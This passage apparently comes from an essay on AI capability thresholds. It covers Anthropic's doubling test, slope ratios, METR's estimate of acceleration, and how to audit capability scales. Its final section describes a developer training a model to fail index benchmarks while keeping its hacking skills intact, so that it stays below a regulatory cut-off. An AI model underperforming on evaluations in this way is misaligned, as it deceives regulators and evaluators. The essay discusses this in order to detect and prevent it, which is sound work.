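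A rule can name a reference model or situation instead of a number. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the cut-off rises whenever a better model appears. Erben and colleagues discuss a similar approach for computation, which would keep the cut-off at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep regulators focused on the frontier, but it would make planning harder for developers, and leading companies could influence the cut-off through what they disclose about their own models. Dangerous models would also fall below the cut-off as the frontier advanced.

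Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider how much risk they add to the risk other companies already create. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could weaken all their safeguards. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold instead uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Rivals' releases cannot shift that baseline, but it becomes harder to estimate as AI use spreads.

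A fixed reference model avoids this problem and still works when someone rescales the index. It doesn't remove measurement error, because the reference model's score is uncertain too. If both scores have a standard error of 2 and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8. Evaluators can often reduce that error by giving both models the same tasks under the same conditions, so that an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. They can do this only while they have access to the reference model, so the rule should require that model's developer to keep a working copy.

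## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

A stored reference model fixes one point on a capability scale. A rule about the speed of progress compares two stretches of the scale, often one that older models covered and one that only the newest have reached. Such a rule therefore depends more on how the scale is spaced than a simple cut-off does.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic can reach it in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress might accelerate dramatically. The second way has two conditions:

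- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

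Anthropic has promised that if it has a model that crosses the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, more computation and better algorithms together multiply a developer's effective computation by 9 in a normal year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18 (2 × 9).

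The wording has changed twice since February, when the test was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy versions that the April revision ruled out that reading. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power.

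The July revision deals with AI that only prevents a slowdown. Suppose capabilities have been rising by 14 points a year, and would now rise by 7 without AI but still rise by 14 with it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue at 14. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway progress, but it means that a model could double the pace of research without triggering the rule.

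### Slope ratios

In its April system card (a safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a way to measure acceleration. The method uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the benchmarks in this version are internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Analysts calculate a slope ratio by splitting the trend at an earlier model, fitting a line to each part, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the ratios for three split points.

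| Split at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is the least reliable, because it depends on a jump between two models released two months apart. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by its human researchers.

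Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and compared it and Mythos Preview with the trend up to Opus 4.6, which it now put at about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above, within the margin of error. This suggests that the jump did not extend to the Opus models, but Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos Preview gave researchers.

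Whether the rate of progress has doubled depends as much on the baseline as on the new models. A new rate of 28.8 points a year would exceed the 27.2 needed to double a baseline of 13.6, but not the 31.4 needed to double the earlier estimate of 15.7.

A slope ratio, like a ratio of temperature differences, stays the same when the scale's unit or zero changes, but changing the spacing between scores can alter it completely. Suppose three models appear at equal intervals and score 130, 140 and 150, and the length of task a model can complete doubles every five points, roughly the relationship Epoch reported when it launched its index.

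| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 130 | 140 | 150 | 1 |
| Index points, doubled, minus 100 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 1 |
| Task length in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy on a benchmark with difficulty 135 and slope 0.1 | 38% | 62% | 82% | 0.8 |

The same three models show steady progress, a fourfold acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the scale used. A company that promised to act if the rate of progress doubled would have to act only if it measured progress in hours, the scale that shows the acceleration.

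### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, contrasts it with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 that left out the newest internal models. Outsiders who track only public models could therefore miss part of an acceleration.

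The confidence interval includes 2, so the data do not show which side of the cut-off Anthropic is on. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is a little under 40%. A company that thought missing a real doubling was twice as bad as a false alarm should act if the chance of a doubling is above one in three. But the interval covers only statistical error, and spacing the index differently could move the whole interval.

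In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version. She also reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

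Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), replied that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy. Outsiders need the index scores to recalculate the ratio, and keeping those secret is harder to justify than keeping research methods secret.

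### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the commentary, so it begins at about the time progress sped up on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

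If Anthropic still used a pre-2024 baseline, ordinary progress in 2025 would have come close to counting as a doubling of the rate of progress on Epoch's index. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline prevents this. But if the 2024 acceleration came from changes in the tests rather than the models, a similar change in the tests could produce another false doubling.

The two-line model fitted better than a single line even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted better in 80% to 90% of random resamples of the data, depending on the penalty. But Epoch did not compare it with a smooth curve, so the analysis is stronger evidence that progress on the index accelerated than that it accelerated suddenly. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

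Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a broader test that fits eight types of curve to four measures and checks how well each predicts later results. Three of the four measures show acceleration: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

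The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because computers can easily check answers. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

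A more serious objection is that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. On Epoch's index, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The index accounts for this correctly only if all benchmark curves have the same basic shape. The original fitting method also penalised extreme slopes, and without that penalty the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the software estimates a slope of 1.5 for a benchmark whose true slope is 2, it overstates a 1-unit gap between two models as 1.33 units.

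METR's time horizons may share the problem, because METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. A long task can amplify a small improvement. If a model's success rate on each independent step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Progress on METR's tasks sped up around the time models had solved most of the short ones. The two measures may therefore agree because both began to rely on more sensitive tests at about the same time. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

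Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and other models do not establish which explanation is correct, because if newer benchmarks also favour reasoning, they would make reasoning models appear to improve faster. The WeirdML result is consistent with both explanations too, since WeirdML has a shallow slope and differs from the tasks developers train on.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by running stored models from before and after 2024 on one new set of tests. The tests would need to cover the whole range of difficulty, have similar slopes throughout, and include many tasks that do not depend on long reasoning. If sharper tests caused the break, it should mostly disappear. If it stayed about the same size, the models probably improved faster, at least on a scale with the usual logistic spacing.

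### A rule for all developers

Anterola and colleagues propose a speed threshold that could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alike. A model would cross it by making AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The factor of five comes from OpenAI, whose threshold is met when a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

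Their procedure has three steps. Evaluators measure progress with Epoch's index, estimate a baseline slope *r*₀ from the company's earlier models, and compare the newest record-setting model with an earlier one:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

where *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date. A company crosses the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because a moving baseline would absorb a gradual acceleration.

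They apply the rule to Mythos Preview using scores read from Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the 16-point gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Measured from Opus 4.6, it would be 3.29, although Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are less than three months apart.

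This baseline covers 2024 and early 2025, but Anterola and colleagues would also allow one from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic's index had risen by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, as Epoch's did, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold with a ratio of about 5.2. The two indices are not directly comparable, so this is only an illustration, but the choice of baseline could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

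Anterola and colleagues show that their rule and Anthropic's involve the same amount of extra progress. Five times the normal rate for three months adds four extra quarters, or one year, and so does twice the normal rate for a year. But a company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without triggering the fivefold rule. That makes the fivefold rule easy for companies to accept as a common minimum, but a poor warning of a sustained doubling.

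Using release dates also lets companies influence the result. If a new model gains 25 points in 100 days, the ratio is about 5.6, but delaying its release by 20 days would lower the ratio to about 4.6. Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors may need access to models before release. They also acknowledge that the rule measures past progress, since a model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

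### Lags in calendar time

Measuring how much later one developer reaches a level that another has already reached reduces the dependence on spacing. In the Epoch data used for the 2024 analysis, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. The first open-weight model to pass that score was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, about seven months later. Converting the scores to hours, or to any other scale that preserves their order, would not change this lag. Measurement error still matters, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

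Anthropic's definition of doubling is partly based on calendar time, because it compares one year of progress with two years at the old pace. If another developer kept to the old pace and took two years to make the progress that Anthropic made in one, Anthropic's pace would be double, whatever scale was used to measure it. In practice, other developers also use AI and learn from the leader's models, so none of them provides a clean comparison. The result would also be known only a year after Anthropic's year of progress ended, because the other developer would need that long to catch up.

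Anthropic therefore has to forecast where the old trend would have gone, and the forecast depends on the scale's spacing. In the example of the three models, the index was rising by 10 points per interval, so the old trend would have reached 150 on the day the third model appeared, which puts that model exactly on schedule. In hours, the old trend was rising by three hours per interval. It would have reached only seven hours by that day and would have needed three more intervals to reach the third model's 16 hours, so on this scale the model is three intervals ahead.

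Analysts can choose a scale on which the old trend was a straight line. Anterola and colleagues, for example, recommend taking the logarithm of a score that grows exponentially. This convention is reasonable because the ratio of the new slope to the old one is then the number of years of progress at the old rate that now occur in one year. But past data can justify the scale's spacing only over the levels that older models reached. The newest models are above those levels, where the straight line is an assumption.

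### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even a perfect measure of speed would not show what caused an acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's contribution would have been less than 1.45 times as fast as before. But METR's judgement relies partly on redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

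Surveys are a weaker source. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had made its technical staff about four times as productive, based on an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the fourfold figure could mean several things. It might mean that staff get as much done as they would without AI if they all worked four times as fast. Or it might mean only that their current tasks, including ones they would otherwise have skipped, would take four times as long without AI.

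Redwood Research offers a rough formula for the first meaning. If staff work *L* times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, then

speed of AI progress = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

The last term is the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If *L* is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an *L* of about 5.3. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about 40. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The required *L* would be 21 with an exponent of 0.3 and 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, both well below 40.

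Redwood Research also criticises Anthropic's argument that, even if AI had caused the jump to Mythos Preview, earlier models would be responsible. It argues that if weaker models had already accelerated research that much, Mythos Preview should accelerate it more.

By November, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Under Redwood Research's formula, this would make progress nearly three times as fast as without AI, well above METR's ratio of 1.9. But the staff were describing the newest model, while METR's ratio covers a year in which weaker models provided most of the help. The staff may also have exaggerated, or measured something other than the speed of their work.

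A company could also track the share of its research that AI leads. If its own models rated that share, people would need to check a sample of the ratings, because changes in how the models rate work could look like changes in the work itself.

Even an accurate figure for the share of research that AI leads does not determine how fast the research goes. Suppose AI leads a quarter of the work. If people would otherwise have done that quarter themselves and now spend no time on it, they can finish the same work about 1.33 times as fast. If that quarter consists of experiments nobody would have bothered to run, the speedup may be close to zero. If AI also helps with the work that people still lead, research could go much more than 1.33 times as fast. To measure the speedup, the company could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI and compare how long projects take with and without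 it, though it may not want to slow any projects if it is racing competitors.

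## Justifying and auditing a scale

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 rests on a long series of inferences, starting from individual benchmark answers. Outsiders can check such an estimate only if whoever produces it writes down each inference and what supports it.

In psychology, construct validity is how well a score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure. Psychologists now treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score, so no test is valid for every purpose. A capability index that helps customers choose a chatbot may be a poor guide for officials who want to know which models could help someone build a weapon.

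Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed that anyone who uses a score should set out the whole argument from the test to the decision. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies this approach to AI and divides the argument into four inferences.

| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects how well the model did the tasks | Correct answer keys, and checks for cheating and leaked questions |
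| Generalisation | The model would do as well on similar tasks | Results on new tasks, reworded questions and repeated runs |
| Extrapolation | The score tracks the attribute outside the test | Results from real work or from trials with real users |
| Decision | The score is good enough for this use | Error rates near the cut-off, and the cost of each mistake |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Even if METR had shown that its tasks closely resemble real work, this would not have settled whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or over 270, because the difference came from how METR scored cheating.

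### An audit of a capability scale

Zhu wanted to measure how fast AI was getting cheaper. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. But developers kept releasing better models at similar prices, so customers were getting more for their money. To allow for this, Zhu fitted thousands of posted prices to the equation

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect.

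The price gradient β is the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. From one month to the next, that change is

change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole estimated fall comes from the capability term, which depends on the distances between models.

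The capability scale comes from an item response model fitted to 4,605 scores for 782 models. Ten anchor benchmarks, which have scores from both older and newer models, link the generations.

The scoring inference failed. A model trained on a benchmark's questions will score higher on that benchmark than its capability warrants. To check for this, Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu instead compared models by year of release and found that six of the nine anchors with enough data worked differently for models from different years. One of the six was WinoGrande, which Ho and colleagues used to fix the zero and unit of their index. Leaked questions could explain the pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

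Zhu could not establish generalisation. Too few models had taken the same tests to show whether capability is one attribute or several.

Zhu's scale correlates at 0.88 with release date and at 0.93 with Epoch's index, but these are easy checks. Zhu thinks almost any competent measure would do as well, and Epoch's index is not a very independent comparison because Zhu's scores come from Epoch's collection. In a stricter check, Zhu estimated ability from the individual questions of five benchmarks and compared the results with the scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, and for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

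The decision inference passed because the estimates were most precise for the most capable models, which developers and leaderboards test on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected those estimates to be the least precise. But a precise estimate can still be at the wrong distance from neighbouring estimates, so this result offers little reassurance to anyone building a price index.

### The same ranking with different spacing

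Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. Across 496 models, the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical order, but the estimated fall in prices changed a lot. The table shows the results for three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates. The gradient is measured in log price per standard deviation of capability.

| Treatment of errors | Median gradient, all ten anchors | Median gradient, without the six | Annual price fall, all ten | Annual price fall, without the six |
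|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.00 | 0.48 | 59% | 32% |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards a typical value | 0.82 | 0.43 | 53% | 30% |
| Use random draws of each model's capability | 0.56 | 0.42 | 40% | 29% |

The gradient roughly halved under two treatments. Under the third, which Zhu had chosen in advance, it fell by a quarter, and the confidence interval for the change in the price trend includes zero. That treatment is known to weaken the estimated link between capability and price, but Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct. The new scale is not necessarily better than the old one, because the same audit produced the list of suspect anchors. In every version, the central estimate has prices falling faster than the 7% for individual models, so the choice of anchors affects the size of the fall more than its direction.

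Two scales can rank models identically and still give different estimates of how much the price of a capability has fallen. In an invented example, model A costs $1 and model B costs $4 in January, and model C appears at $4 in July. One scale puts A, B and C at 0, 2 and 3, and another puts them at 0, 2 and 2.5. On both scales, January's prices double with each unit of capability, so a model as capable as C would have cost $8 in January on the first scale and about $5.66 on the second. By July, the price of that capability has fallen by 50% on the first scale and by 29% on the second.

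The problem is that some parts of the scale were stretched more than others, which comparing ranks cannot detect. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not have mattered, because doubling every gap in capability halves the gradient everywhere.

### The Evaluation Card and a measurement theory for AI

Zhu's audit assumes that one number can represent capability. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators should justify such assumptions, because every benchmark score depends on some theory of capability. Reporting an average score, for example, treats every question as equally informative and every error as random. Other theories describe capability as a set of separate skills, where a question may require all of them or any one.

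Suppose half of a cyber benchmark tests finding security flaws and half tests exploiting them. Model A solves everything in the first half and nothing in the second, while model B solves half of each. Both score 50%. If an attack needs one success of each kind, and the successes are independent, A never completes it and B completes it a quarter of the time.

Jo and Wilson add that theories developed for people usually treat mistakes as random, whereas AI models' results shift systematically with wording, settings and context. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, so an evaluator who generalises from the score assumes that the effects of wording average out.

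Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document and justify their modelling choices for others to scrutinise. A publisher who filled in the card for a capability index would have to explain why a single ability is enough. But Jo and Wilson think no theory is strictly better than the others, so two publishers could fill in the card honestly and still report different abilities for the same model.

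Perrier proposes a formal measurement theory for the whole field. It would combine the representational theory (which gives the conditions for a scale to exist), measure theory (the mathematics behind probability), and the practices of metrology and psychometrics. Researchers would have to define what they measure at every level, from computer chips to effects on society. They would also have to agree on a standard way to describe AI systems and state which transformations preserve a measurement's meaning. Perrier thinks it would also be useful to prove that a sound scale is impossible where that is the case, because properties that are hard to measure are also hard to control.

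If the programme succeeded, safety engineers could use reliability engineering tools, which require variables with known scale types. The programme would require many laboratories to cooperate, whereas a single evaluator can fill in a card now. Even a complete theory might show only that Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths represent the same results equally well, and legislators would still have to choose between them.

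### An audit in seven steps

A reviewer can combine these ideas into a procedure:

1. Name the attribute and the policy use. Write down what the rule should detect and what happens when a model crosses the line.
2. Declare the admissible transformations. Say which changes to the numbers would leave the scale equally good, and give the evidence, such as cancellation tests, for any structure beyond order.
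3. Re-run the decision under rival transformations. Apply several increasing functions to the scores and the cut-off, and see whether any decision changes.
4. Repeat the decision on a second scale, preferably one built from different tests.
5. Check external criteria. Compare the scores with an outcome that matters outside the tests and shares no data with the index.
6. Fix the rules for re-basing the scale and adopting new versions before the next results arrive.
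7. Record who chose the values, including the cut-off and the relative cost of each mistake, along with their reasons and interests.

Step 3 can matter even without a threshold. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis index tend to be more averse to tedious tasks. Without Google's Gemini models, the p-value for this link was 0.05 using the sizes of the gaps between scores and 0.11 using only ranks. They prefer the first figure because it takes magnitudes into account, which is a good reason only if the gaps in the index are meaningful.

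*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a useful example to follow for step 4. It examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and used Epoch's index to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. The typical gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. The typical gap was 12.63 points in papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available.

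Gringras and Salahshoor then repeated the analysis with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and with the Artificial Analysis index. The overall gap was positive and grew on both scales. The typical gap within families was about 112 points on the Elo scale but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. They cannot tell whether the zero comes from ties between scores, from model names that share an entry, or from some other difference between the scales.

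On Epoch's index, the gap within families had to be positive, because it was calculated only from papers where the other model scored higher. A zero or negative gap could have appeared only on the alternative scales. The gap was also fragile. Nearly two thirds of these papers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and moving GPT-4's release date by one day cut the typical gap to 8.54 points.

### "Duties apply at index 160"

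Suppose legislators want to cover models that can break into a well-defended company without expert help. They write "duties apply at index 160", using Epoch's general index. If they name the attribute they want to measure, hacking ability, they can see that the index doesn't match it, because a model that specialises in hacking can score below 160 on a general index.

The rule as written only requires the scale to rank results, but officials may add calculations that require more. Suppose they test a model under two sets of conditions and get scores of 155 and 164. The average is 159.5, which is below the cut-off of 160, so no duty applies. If they instead convert the scores to task length, which doubles every five points, the results are 0.5 and 1.74 times the length at 160. These average 1.12, so the duty applies. The officials could avoid the conflict by always using the higher score.

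For the second scale, the reviewer can find a stored model that scores 160 and use its score on a different index as the new cut-off. Wherever that cut-off is set, some models will still be above the cut-off on one index and below it on the other. For example, a cut-off of 165 on Epoch's general index would cover GPT-6 Astra but not Claude Fable 5.1. No cut-off on the software engineering index could do the same, because Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra there.

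Evaluators can check the scale against a simulated attack, using stored models that score between 150 and 170. Newer models are better at almost everything, so including models from 2023 would make scores and attack results agree more closely overall than they do near the cut-off.

The rule should also name the stored model, so that the cut-off moves to that model's new score whenever Epoch refits the index. An unnoticed change of method can distort an estimate, as Zhu's study shows. An earlier version estimated that prices fell by about 52% a year, using data up to August 2026. But nearly all the August prices came from a different source, and the 203 models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero. Ending the period in July reduced the estimate to 40%. Zhu made this change after seeing the August result, which broke a rule set in advance, and reports both estimates.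 Regulators who depart from their own rules should also report the results with and without the change.

Finally, the record should include who chose 160 and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If the results of the simulated attack broadly agree with the index, the reviewer can accept 160 as a threshold for choosing which models to test for cyber risk. Even then, a score of 160 would be poor evidence that a particular model can carry out an attack.

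### Acting before a scale is validated

Regulators might never use a number if they had to complete all seven steps first, because AI models change faster than researchers can validate tests, and a company that dislikes a rule can keep asking for more studies.

However, declaring the transformations, trying rival ones and recording who made the choices take only some arithmetic and a written record. Zhu carried out a full audit as the sole author, using public data and no outside funding. But the audit produced estimates from 29% to 59% a year, so regulators should not expect validation to produce a single agreed figure. They can instead require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. A reliable ranking may be enough to require a report or a further test, while a ban should need much more. They can also give an untested cut-off an expiry date, so that it lapses if nobody audits it.

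Refusing to use an imperfect scale can also cause errors. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software by tracking individual products, without this kind of quality adjustment. By Zhu's central estimates, a method like this would miss 78% to 92% of the fall in AI prices.

An unvalidated scale is most useful when it ranks cases reliably, there are many cases to decide, and the people who would otherwise judge them disagree or have a stake in the result. Gringras and Salahshoor chose Epoch's index as the "least-bad option" for similar reasons. Release dates could not separate Claude 3 Opus from the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day, and expert rankings would have left more room for the researchers' discretion. Human judgement can also be unstable, as the repeated ratings of software flaws showed.

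Case-by-case judgement is better for a few unusual, high-stakes models, such as one trained mainly on biology. Any error in a scale will affect every model of that kind, whereas the errors of independent judges partly cancel out. Regulators can use both, as the AI Act allows.

### When developers aim at the number

A measure often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Developers already have a reason to score well, and in Zhu's data they reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, the benchmarks that hold the scale together, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

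Customers and investors would reward high scores, but a duty that starts at a score of 160 would also give developers a reason to score low. A company could train its model to fail some of the benchmarks in the index while leaving its hacking skills intact, or release the version that scored 159. Regulators could not correct for gaming by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because they would not know whether a particular score was too high or too low.

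An unusual number of models just below 160 would be a warning sign, but with only a few leading models a year, the cluster could easily arise by chance. Auditors could also adapt Zhu's test for leaked questions and check whether a benchmark works differently for models released after the rule took effect. As with the anchors, a difference could have other causes.

Regulators can make gaming harder by running the tests themselves on tasks that developers have not seen. Outside reviewers will find secret tasks harder to check, but regulators can publish the tasks once they are no longer in use. Regulators should also repeat the simulated attack on models released after the duty begins. Agreement between the index and the attack on older models is weak evidence that the two will agree on newer ones, because developers had no reason to keep the older models below 160.
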